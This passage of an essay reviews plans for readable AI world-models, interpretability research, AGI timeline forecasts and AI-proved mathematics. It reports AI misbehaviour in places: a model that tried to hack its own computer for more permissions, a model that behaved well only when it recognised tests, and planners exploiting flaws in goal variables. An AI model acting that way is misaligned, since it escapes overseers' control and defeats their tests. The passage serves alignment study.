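A commenter who works on program induction, the automatic discovery of programs from data, thought the plan would need a revolution in that field. Ruthenis replied that the field's tools might be the wrong ones, and that before cars, travelling at 120 km/h would have seemed to require a revolution in horse-breeding. The commenter could not see what Ruthenis would do differently, since researchers in program induction already used neural networks and hierarchies of concepts. Ruthenis offered to explain in private, so his public case still leaves out the most important method.

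Another commenter cited a 2006 theorem by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. It implies that more powerful predictors have to be more complex. Ruthenis replied that a complex thing can still be easy to navigate. Anyone can look up a Wikipedia article and follow its links without holding the whole site in their head. This is a good answer, because the theorem limits how short a powerful model can be but doesn't imply that the model must be disorganised.

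Byrnes raised a different problem. There is no end to what one could learn about the world, so something has to decide what is worth learning. Someone who cared about wrinkled shirts, for example, could discover far more about them than anyone has ever known. Byrnes thinks making these choices requires an agent that wants things. Ruthenis replied that people could choose the data and combine the model's concepts themselves when they needed a new one. Our minds don't store the idea of a triangular lightbulb, but we can produce it on request. Ruthenis's approach seems workable for organising existing knowledge, but it is less convincing for inventions, because the number of possible combinations is enormous and a person would have to know which ones to try.

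A utility maximiser's goal could direct its learning, but its designers need a fairly good world-model before they can write that goal. They also can't leave agents out of the data, which is one of Ruthenis's main precautions, because an AI whose goal is human flourishing has to model people. Ruthenis suggested this precaution after a commenter warned that an accurate world-model would contain models of scheming agents, which might try to escape or influence the people using it. He thought a model of biology or physics might be enough for his purposes.

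### Checking plans and answering questions

Two better-known proposals also separate the world-model from the AI that acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) combines a world-model with a safety specification, which defines acceptable outcomes, and a verifier, which checks a proof that the AI meets the specification. For the vault, the specification might require the chance of injuring a guard to stay below one in a million. The planning AI could remain unreadable, because people would rely on the proof. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed this approach with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led.

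The proof applies to the real world only as far as the world-model is accurate. Byrnes objects that nobody can prove what an AGI will do in the real world, because no formal system contains the real world. But engineers rely on mathematical models of bridges and aircraft, with a margin for error, so the approach could suit a power grid or a factory, though an AGI that deals with people all day would need a model of much more than that.

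Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, contributed to that paper and in 2025 proposed a "Scientist AI", which he founded the non-profit LawZero to develop. One part of it would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would answer questions by weighing those theories. It would have no goals in the world, but people could use it to block dangerous actions by other AIs. If $T$ is a theory, $D$ the data and $a$ a proposed action, the chance of harm is

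$$P(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(\text{harm} \mid a, T)$$

Suppose a theory with a probability of 0.9 implies a 0.1% chance that an action causes harm, and a rival theory with a probability of 0.1 implies a 20% chance. Weighted by these probabilities, the overall chance of harm is about 2.1%, so a system with a limit of 1% would block the action even though the risk is below the limit under the leading theory.

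Ruthenis's model would supply knowledge, Dalrymple's would support proofs, and Bengio's would answer questions. None has to contain a complete account of what people value. Dalrymple's and Bengio's do need a definition of harm, and a strong planner could exploit any gap in it. These designs reduce what people have to specify, but much of the work on concepts remains.

### World-models that language models write

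Language models can already write small world-models as programs. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game and records of five matches, and had it write a Python simulator. They tested the program against the records and returned any errors to Gemini to fix. A standard planner then used the simulator to choose moves.

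The researchers tried ten games, four of which they had invented. Gemini wrote accurate simulators for the five games with no hidden information, including a version of chess. In nine of the ten games, the planner did at least as well as Gemini did when choosing its own moves. Gin rummy was the hardest to model because its scoring has many stages. After 500 calls to Gemini, the gin rummy simulator still got about a quarter of the test transitions wrong.

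In these experiments the language model had written rules to work from. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, wanted programs that describe a world from observation alone. They used two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. From fewer than 1,000 frames of play, a language model wrote hundreds of small programs, each giving one rule. One might predict that a player who touches a skull dies, and another that pressing left on a platform moves the player left at a certain speed. The system combines their predictions by multiplying them:

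$$P(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(o_{t+1} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

Here $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $p_i$ is the prediction of program $i$, and $\theta_i$ is that program's weight. A program that doesn't favour any outcome treats them all as equally likely, so it has no effect. The system fits the weights to the observations and deletes programs whose weights are very low. People can therefore read the programs one at a time and see which ones matter.

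The table compares PPO, a common method for training a neural network by trial and error, with a planner that used these programs. Pong scores run from −21 to 21.

| Method | Practice in the game | Pong | Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs and planner | Up to 3,000 steps | −12.3 | 100 |
| PPO | 100,000 steps | −21.0 | 0 |
| PPO | 20 million steps | 17.0 | 0 |

The programs learned much faster, but a network with enough training was far better at Pong. The world-model for Montezuma's Revenge was more than 4,000 lines long and predicted the whole next frame correctly on only 31% of test frames. Its input was a list of objects, such as skulls and ladders, rather than the screen image. The list came from a detector that the researchers had to repair by hand for each game. A similar world-model for the vault would first need a reliable diamond detector.

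A later system, in *One Life to Learn* (2025), learned rules for a more varied world with random events, such as a zombie that tends to chase the player. It too received a list of objects instead of pictures. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) likewise limits its method to worlds whose rules somebody can write down, and leaves pixel-based worlds to neural networks. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that people must build such programs separately for each environment, whereas an AGI would need one model for everything.

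### Does readable code help the AI?

Developers under pressure will be more willing to use readable world-models if these models also make an AI more capable. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) tested this on 25 puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. An AI agent wrote a Python model of each game, checked that it reproduced everything seen so far, and repeatedly simplified it. The simplification was a rough substitute for the compression Ruthenis wants. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the games.

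A follow-up paper, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026), compared agents that had to keep a working Python model with agents that only had to keep notes in English. Both could run code. With GPT-5.5, requiring a Python model without any checks lowered the score. Adding simplification helped in three of four settings, and the version with exact checks always scored highest, sometimes by a small margin.

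With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort, both the checked version and the notes-only version completed all 183 levels. The checked version scored about 99% for efficiency and the notes-only version about 96%, but the checked version used more than three times as much compute. The games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol came out, so it may have seen some of them in training. Still, the results suggest that a strong model can do nearly as well without writing its world-model as code. The notes are readable too, but the predictions come from the network, so designers could not define a goal over the variables in the notes and expect that goal to govern the plans.

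Readable code can also be wrong in ways that tests miss. In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) had language models write simulators for a board game but left one rule out of the instructions. The rule decides about half of all games between competent players, but only 2.5% of games between players who move at random. A simulator without the rule could pass every test on random games, but a planner that used such a simulator lost 1.6 games for every one it won.

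If a random game triggers a rule with probability $r$, the chance that $N$ test games all miss it is $(1-r)^N$. For this rule, 100 games would miss it about 8% of the time. For a rule that comes up once in 10,000 games, 1,000 games would miss it about 90% of the time. Showing the language models more examples did not help, because they translated the rules they were given and did not work out the missing one. In another game, adding one test game played by a competent planner exposed the error. For an AGI, designers could run such tests only on plans that are safe to try.

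A person who reads the code has a better chance of noticing a missing rule, but only if they know what should be there. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes programs for a robot arm with two joints. All the existing methods the researchers tried produced programs that treated the fingertip as a freely moving point, instead of working out its position from the joints. An engineer could spot that mistake at once, but the equivalent mistake in a program about what makes people flourish would be much harder to spot.

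### Networks with most connections removed

OpenAI has tried making the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

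The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its performance. The remaining network was about 16 times smaller than the one left by doing the same to an ordinary model of similar ability. The quotation-mark task needed nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

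In another task, the model had to track whether one list was inside another. The researchers found that it did this by averaging a signal over all the text so far. They correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause the model to misjudge the nesting. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. People rarely understand a network well enough to predict a new failure from its connections, so this result is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible label for a neuron.

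Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the leading ones. Instead, they suggest building readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, to learn what to look for in stronger systems. They also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with adapters to translate between the two. Changing how the sparse model represented the type of quotation mark then changed what the ordinary model wrote. Designers might one day use a sparse model in this way to read and control how an ordinary model represents one important concept.

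Even weight-sparse models are mostly unexplained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, switched off one weight at a time and had a language model describe the passages where this made a difference. To test a description, they restored the weight only where the description applied. If the description is good, this recovers most of the lost performance, while restoring the weight everywhere else recovers little. About 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model had a description that held up reliably on new text, far more than the 0.4% in an ordinary small model.

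### A million meaningless names

Byrnes doubts that code would be much clearer than a network at the scale of an AGI. The researcher behind a similar project disagreed, citing a network that learns a simple kind of arithmetic by a roundabout method involving waves. The obvious program for the same arithmetic takes a line or two and is much easier to read. Byrnes replied that this case was unusual because the program contains no unlabelled quantities, while an AGI's world-model would contain a great many. He thought a more realistic comparison was between an image-recognition network of 100 million weights and a program of five million lines with a million nonsense variable names. He said the program would be slightly easier to understand, but that this was "not a huge difference".

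The researcher replied that one can automatically rewrite code in a clearer form without changing what it does, and guessed that some readable but less accurate image-recognition programs need at most a few hundred lines. Byrnes thought the rewriting would only make a hopelessly obscure program somewhat less obscure. He added that people can recognise tens of thousands of kinds of object, far too many for a program that short.

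Ruthenis would answer that a million variables are manageable if each has a simple definition in terms of others, like Wikipedia articles. Designers looking for "diamond" would have to read only the definitions it depends on. That would be an advantage over a neural network, but it depends on his unproven claim about short descriptions. Language models today write programs with sensible names because they learned from human code. However, a variable called "diamond" may still count fakes, and the familiar name could make people less likely to check.

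### Could the research bring AGI sooner?

Byrnes also objects that the plan could be dangerous if it succeeded. A method that could learn a compact model of the whole world would be a major advance in AI, and somebody could attach a planner to it. He expects such a method to need far less computing power than language models, perhaps by orders of magnitude, so many more people could build AGI and it would be much harder to govern. The method would also learn from less data, so the world might have less time with mediocre AGIs before much stronger ones arrived. It might also lack some advantages of language models, which rely on human concepts and write out much of their reasoning.

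A milder version of this worry applies to interpretability in general. A tool that shows how a model works, but gives no reliable way to change its aims, may mostly help developers make the model more capable. Sparse networks probably pose less of this risk for now because they are so inefficient.

Ruthenis agreed that the details of a powerful compression method should stay secret. He said he would share them only with people who understand the danger, and noted that companies manage to keep commercial secrets. A commenter replied that OpenAI and Anthropic might have given similar assurances when they started, and that developers had soon turned language models into agents. Ruthenis said he was painfully aware of such precedents. Byrnes, who regularly urges people not to work out the brain's learning algorithm, said he could grudgingly accept such secret work by someone with good judgement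 about when to share it.

Secrecy would be harder to rely on for the utility-maximiser design. Ruthenis could stop once he had a model that answers questions, but designers of a utility maximiser would also build a planner and make its goal easy to replace. Anyone who stole the finished system could replace the goal too.

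## How long would the research take, and how long is there?

In 2022 neither tailcalled nor Byrnes gave a figure for how long the work would take. Several researchers have since given one, and we can now compare some of their estimates with what happened. The researchers don't all define success the same way. Some want to choose an AI's goal, while others would settle for finding out what is wrong with the AI.

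### Three estimates

At the end of 2023, Ruthenis was fairly optimistic that theoretical research would produce a robust solution to alignment in time. He set himself a "semi-arbitrary" deadline of 2030 and expected solid intermediate results by the end of 2025. In September 2025 he wrote in *Research Agenda* that he was pretty satisfied with how the work was going. He thought a small group of researchers, perhaps followed by a larger engineering effort, might finish in three to five years, and that under a decade was definitely realistic. That would mean finishing between 2028 and 2030 on the optimistic estimate, or by 2035 on the cautious one.

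The deadline was the same, but Ruthenis now had an easier goal. He wanted only his readable world-model, because too few competent people were working on alignment itself and too many of the steps had to happen one after another. He had barely started on one part of that plan, so his estimate of three to five years is largely a guess about how hard an unfamiliar problem will be. More money might help. He could cover himself for a year with $40,000, but he thought he could probably use $1 million a year by hiring ten mathematicians and engineers.

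Wentworth and Lorell's idea of success is closer to the utility-maximiser proposal, because they want to understand abstraction well enough to retarget an AI's search. At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that they would need to be roughly three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. He thought this was possible, because working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive.

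That year they had also spent three or four months on a shortcut, an image editor meant to let people change natural latents inside an image-generating network, for example to move one person's head. It didn't work very well, and they learned little from the failure. Wentworth had largely given up hope that the field would settle on a shared approach and speed up as a result. He put the chance of a good outcome below 50%.

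A year later, Wentworth and Lorell's *The Plan − 2025 Update* described natural latents as a major foothold and said their main task was to find the next one, though they didn't yet know what it would look like. The update gives no new figure for their productivity, but one commenter thought they were not making much progress for people who had said they were within a factor of three or four of being on track. That factor is hard to interpret for work like this, because working four times as fast cuts the time to a quarter when a project needs a known amount of engineering, but has a much less predictable effect when it needs an idea that nobody has had.

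Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hoped for something easier to achieve in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an "MRI for AI" that would reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced models. He would "bet strongly" on having one within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. Anthropic also aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in its models by 2027.

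Amodei worried that this would be too late. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, which by his own figures would be three to nine years before the scanner. Researchers had so far found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized Claude model, but he believed that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case they had found about 3% at most.

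Amodei compares the scan to a medical one. Developers would use it to find a problem, try to fix the problem with further training, and scan again to see whether the fix had worked. Such a scan is useful even if it misses some faults, but a variable in a planner's goal has to meet a higher standard.

Researchers may diagnose a problem correctly and still not know what to change. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos, which sometimes tried to hack the computer it was running on to give itself more permissions. Researchers found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did this. Blocking those features made the model more aggressive, because it had been using them in thoughts like "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it".

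### The field changes course

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up the goal of fully understanding AI models. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, had once hoped to reverse-engineer them completely. In a July interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said he thought that identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, should help people cope without full understanding, provided they combined interpretability with other methods.

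In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained that the team had changed strategy because it was disappointed with the progress of more ambitious work, including its own. Most existing methods struggled with large models that act as agents and reason at length. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and networks often compensated when researchers disabled a part, which made experiments hard to interpret. Networks designed to be readable showed no sign of becoming efficient enough to use for the leading models.

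The Google DeepMind team now starts with something that would help AGI go well, then looks for a task on today's models that measures progress towards it. It tries the simplest methods first and aims to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. One reason it gives is that it thinks AGI is likely enough within two to five years to favour work that would be useful by then.

Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which found no misbehaviour. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the tests, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. The researchers were able to repair the test while understanding very little of what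 was going on inside the model.

This change is less discouraging for the utility-maximiser proposal than it might seem, because tailcalled asked only for a few variables. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that simple methods work better than sparse autoencoders when researchers already know which concept they want to find.

A variable used as an AI's goal has to be more reliable than a monitor. A monitor that catches 90% of an AI's bad plans makes people much safer, but if a diamond variable is right about only 90% of plans, a strong planner can exploit the other 10%. Researchers who aim for useful tools will rarely go on to make a variable reliable enough to serve as a goal, because that extra work does little for today's models.

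One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* saw the change as part of a wider retreat in which much of the field no longer aspires to solve alignment. The commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, or that a ten-year limit would have helped them do better. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. The team accepts that some researchers should do open-ended research, but thinks too many already prefer it.

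Leo Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse networks, argues for continuing the research in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He says AGI will probably look very different from current models. Researchers are more likely to know whether a method will still work on a new kind of system if they understand why it works than if they only know from trial and error that it does.

Gao also thinks progress is measurable. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention heads, the parts that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved more than 1,500 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new work, because the team trained its networks to be readable, while the earlier researchers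 studied an ordinary one. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can devise.

He thinks the field could produce a fully readable version of GPT-1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2018. That would be a real achievement, but a long way from AGI. One supporter in the comments said that a "promising" research programme should mean one that could lead somewhere in ten years, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Another commenter thought people could never fully understand an AI because it contains too much detail about the world.

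Goodfire was more hopeful in 2025. It believed researchers could learn to design AI systems deliberately before superintelligence was widely deployed, though it didn't think success was guaranteed. Its best argument was that hardly anyone had tried. It guessed that there were fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers in the world, most with only a few years' experience. A field that small could grow quickly, but adding researchers would help less with steps that have to happen in order.

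In September 2026, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that interpretability was exciting again after a discouraging couple of years, but that its tools were still only good enough "to help around the edges". The week before, critics had accused OpenAI of weakening GPT-6's chain of thought, the written reasoning that lets people follow what a model is planning. Some people suggested using interpretability instead, but experts in the field replied that it was not good enough yet. Anthropic may still meet its goal for 2027, but the experts' reply makes that goal look ambitious.

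### How soon is AGI?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its AI timelines in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

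In the same month, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg forecast when "minimal AGI" would arrive, meaning an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which included superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events), gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on whether anyone can score predictions of AGI, includes the panel's definition.

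| Forecaster | What they forecast | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | Median 2050 |
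| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | Median 2047 |

The panel's medians assume that AGI arrives this century. The superforecasters gave that an 80% chance, so they think there is only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2047.

The gap of about 20 years reflects a disagreement about the speed of progress, not different definitions. Lifland and colleagues expect an AI that beats top experts at virtually everything much sooner than the panel expects one that beats a 90th-percentile professional, even though the first is harder to build. Definitions still matter for checking who was right. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so it is unclear how to score the prediction.

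A report by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had the most influence on the AI Futures Project's new forecast. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% under even their most aggressive model.

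They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, using several methods. Their main model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of how much AI sped up their work gave mid-2028. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. The modelling also depends heavily on one rough estimate for one company.

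The group's forecasts have changed before. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. They later raised the estimate to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. According to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026*, forecasters generally shortened their timelines during 2023 and 2024, lengthened them during 2025, and shortened them again in early 2026.

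Past accuracy favours the shorter forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what the leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. If the same held for AGI, it would take one to three years to arrive when they expected it in one. But 18 months is a short record, and people who correctly predict the next few models may still be wrong about how far those models are from AGI.

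### If language models are not the route

Byrnes thinks the important forecasts concern a kind of AI other than language models. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that people who are impressed by what language models can do forget what the models can't do. His example is writing a business plan, founding a company and growing it over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help. He thought language models fell "wildly, comically short" of this, and that doing well on very hard exam questions would not change that.

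He expects a superintelligence that learns like a brain to arrive in five to 25 years, though he accepts that it could take more or less time. If he is right that language models won't become AGI, researchers have much longer than the AI Futures Project expects. Trends in the speed of work at Anthropic would then be weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, unless that work leads to the new kind of AI.

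But researchers would also have a harder job. Nobody has yet invented the algorithm that Byrnes expects, so researchers can't start studying its world-model, and some of what they have learned from language models might not apply to it. Wentworth similarly worries that findings about today's networks will not carry over to future ones. Google DeepMind's team thinks that if dangerous AI arrives soon, the first systems will probably be fairly similar to current language models, which is one reason the team is willing to concentrate on those models.

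Byrnes also lists four problems with relying on interpretability for a brain-like AGI. Some of its knowledge might never be understandable, like the thousands of unspoken habits that make a good salesperson charming. If each entry in its world-model takes careful study, people will not get through millions of them. The AGI would keep learning, so they might have to keep pausing it to examine it again. And a company that kept pausing its AGI could lose to a more careless competitor. Extra years before anyone invents the algorithm would help with general theory, but much less with studying that AGI's concepts.

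### A race between two waits

A simple calculation shows how much depends on these estimates. Suppose the research will take an unknown time with a median of $m_R$ years, and AGI will arrive after an unknown time with a median of $m_A$ years. Suppose also that the two times are independent and exponential, which means that each event is equally likely to happen in any given month if it hasn't happened yet. The chance that the research finishes first is then

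$$P(\text{research first}) = \frac{1/m_R}{1/m_R + 1/m_A} = \frac{m_A}{m_A + m_R}$$

With medians of eight years for the research and two for AGI, the chance that the research finishes first is 2/10, or 0.2. If researchers worked four times as fast, which is about the speed-up that Wentworth and Lorell wanted, the median for the research would fall to two years and the chance would rise only to 0.5.

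Nobody has measured either median. Eight years is within Amodei's range for a reliable scanner, but the utility-maximiser proposal needs more than a scanner. Two years is a little longer than the AI Futures Project's forecast suggests, and much shorter than the panel's. For other medians, the table gives the chance that the research finishes before AGI arrives.

| Median for the research | AGI in 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 20 years |
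|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 4 years | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 8 years | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| 16 years | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.56 |

Whether the research takes two years or 16, it will probably finish before AGI arrives if the panel's forecast is right, and too late if the AI Futures Project's is right.

The model favours the research in several ways. An exponential wait with a median of eight years gives an 8% chance of finishing in the first year, which is implausible for work with many sequential steps. If the research took exactly eight years and AGI still had a median wait of two, the chance of the research finishing first would be $2^{-8/2}$, or about 0.06 instead of 0.2.

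Developers would also need time to apply the finished methods to the AGI's own world-model. If this took a year, the chance of 0.2 would fall to 0.14. If there is also only a 70% chance that the problem has a workable solution, the chance falls further, to 0.10.

A single median for AGI also hides the disagreement between Byrnes and the other forecasters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that language models lead to AGI, with a median of one year, and a 20% chance that Byrnes is right, with a median of 15. If the research has a median of eight years, the chance that it finishes first is

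$$0.8 \times \frac{1}{1+8} + 0.2 \times \frac{15}{15+8} \approx 0.09 + 0.13 = 0.22$$

About 60% of that comes from the case where Byrnes is right, even though that case is much less likely than the other. So someone who expects AGI very soon could still have reason to work on theory that takes a decade, because success is most likely if their forecast is wrong. The theory would have to apply to AIs that don't exist yet, which is why Gao argues for deeper understanding.

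The least realistic assumption may be that the two waits are independent. Faster progress in AI would bring AGI closer and could also speed up the research. AI's help improves the odds that the research finishes first only if it speeds up the research more than it speeds up the development of AGI. For example, if the research would take four times as long as AGI and AI shortened both waits by the same factor, AGI would still arrive first.

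## Can AI research labour or a slowdown close the gap?

In 2022 tailcalled expected that finding a variable in an AI's world-model would get easier as AI improved. One possible reason is that stronger models have cleaner concepts. tailcalled had noticed that developers kept getting good abstractions from AI even though they built in surprisingly little structure. The other possible reason is that AI can do some of the research, as it was already doing by the end of 2026.

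Ruthenis described the most favourable case in a footnote to *Research Agenda*. He thought his plan was not far from being fully formalised. Once it was, mathematical AIs could take it over and cut years of mathematical research to about zero. He expected AIs that were superhuman only at mathematics to arrive before any general AI that could kill everyone. But he didn't rely on this, because he doubted that language models would improve so quickly.

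### Proofs that a computer can check

The mathematical AIs arrived within about a year. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim in algebra, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving a large class of problems with no known fast solution. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) discusses the proof. In November Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. One researcher told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem, "the first thing is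 to see if GPT solves ...".

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A version of 76,000 lines appeared five days later. Someone who read one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would need about eight years for the first version and about two weeks for the second. But to trust the result, people need to check only that the statement and its definitions express the Riemann hypothesis, because the computer checks the rest.

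To get this kind of help, researchers need a precisely stated problem. Only some parts of the utility-maximiser proposal have reached that stage.

| Question | Precise enough for a proof? |
|---|---|
| When can one model's natural latent be translated into another's? | Yes |
| How hard can a planner search before errors in its goal dominate? | Yes, given assumptions about the errors |
| How can a program learn a concept from many samples that contain it? | Nearly |
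| How can it recognise that concept in unfamiliar data? | Not yet |
| How does training turn patterns in the world into structures in a network? | No |
| Does this variable in this network track diamonds? | No, but experiments can test it |
| What makes a human life go well? | No |

Learning a concept from samples is marked "nearly" ready because Ruthenis thinks it mainly needs the right definitions. These would distinguish information that several parts of a system share, information that only one part carries, and information that appears only when parts are combined. He expects machine learning to do the rest. For most of the questions marked "no", the hard part is finding the right definition, and the proofs of 2026 are much weaker evidence that AI can do that.

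### A proof about natural latents

AI has already settled one open question in Wentworth and Lorell's theory of natural latents. You can work out a strict natural latent from either of two parts of the world. A looser kind requires only that, once you have seen one part, the other adds no information about the latent.

Suppose a room's temperature affects both whether a mirror fogs and whether you get goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, neither helps you predict the other. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know it exactly. The temperature is therefore a natural latent only in the looser sense. If the mirror fogs at about the same temperatures that give you goose pimples, "cold enough to fog the mirror" is approximately a natural latent in the strict sense.

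Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that whenever a good latent of the looser kind exists, a strict one that is nearly as good exists too. This would be useful because the looser kind is easier to look for in data. They spent most of four months on the problem and announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* in August 2025 (∃ means "there exists"). Two other researchers then found an invalid step, which nobody could repair. In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, after about a month of experiments in which language models wrote proofs in Lean.

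Let $X$ and $Y$ be the two parts and $V$ any latent. The theorem guarantees a variable $\Gamma$, which you can calculate exactly from the two parts together, such that

$$I(X;Y \mid \Gamma) + H(\Gamma \mid X) + H(\Gamma \mid Y) \le C\,\big[\,I(X;Y \mid V) + I(V;X \mid Y) + I(V;Y \mid X)\,\big]$$

Here $I$ is the information that two things share and $H$ is remaining uncertainty, both in bits. The left side is the total error of $\Gamma$ as a strict natural latent, and the bracket is the total error of $V$ as a looser natural latent. The constant $C$ is the same in every case.

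The first version proved this with $C = 1771$. If the looser latent has an error of 0.001 bits, the bound on the strict one's error is then 1.77 bits, which is useless for a yes-or-no concept that carries at most one bit. Other people working with AI lowered $C$ to 698 and later to 96, which reduces the bound in this example to about 0.1 bits. Numerical tests suggest that the true value of $C$ is about 2.

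AI help was not always so productive. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable to prove a similar result. The model found and fixed flaws in its argument dozens of times, and he gave up because he couldn't tell how much of the argument was valid.

A reader of Lorell's announcement worried that the AI might have proved something slightly different from what Lorell intended. Someone else had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the announcement, and showed that the new proof also established that version. Still, the worry was reasonable. When a contributor used GPT-5.6 to extend the theorem to more than two parts, his first result covered a weaker kind of natural latent than he had meant, which he later corrected.

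Lorell did not write the proof out in ordinary prose, because he considered it unfit for human readers. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the real product of mathematical work is human understanding and that theorems are only a by-product. By that standard, the new proof has achieved little so far. Designers who only want to know how large an error might be could still use the theorem, but researchers looking for the next idea would learn more from a proof they could follow.

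This is a success for Ruthenis's prediction, since AI proved in about a month what two specialists had failed to prove in a year. But people had already found the definitions and stated the conjecture, and one contributor thought the problem was not particularly important to the wider study of natural abstractions.

### AI as an interpretability researcher

Researchers have to run experiments to find the diamond variable in a particular network, and AI has less of a track record with experiments. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a January 2026 research agenda from Oxford, Barez proposes an AI agent that would do much of this work. For example, a medical AI might suspect iron deficiency because it is common in patients of a certain age. The doctor knows that this assumption doesn't hold for this patient and tells the agent.

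The agent uses the correction to form a hypothesis about which parts of the network encode the assumption, then locates them with interpretability tools. It tries several edits to the network, predicts their side effects and makes the least damaging one permanent. It then checks that the AI can still recognise iron deficiency in other patients.

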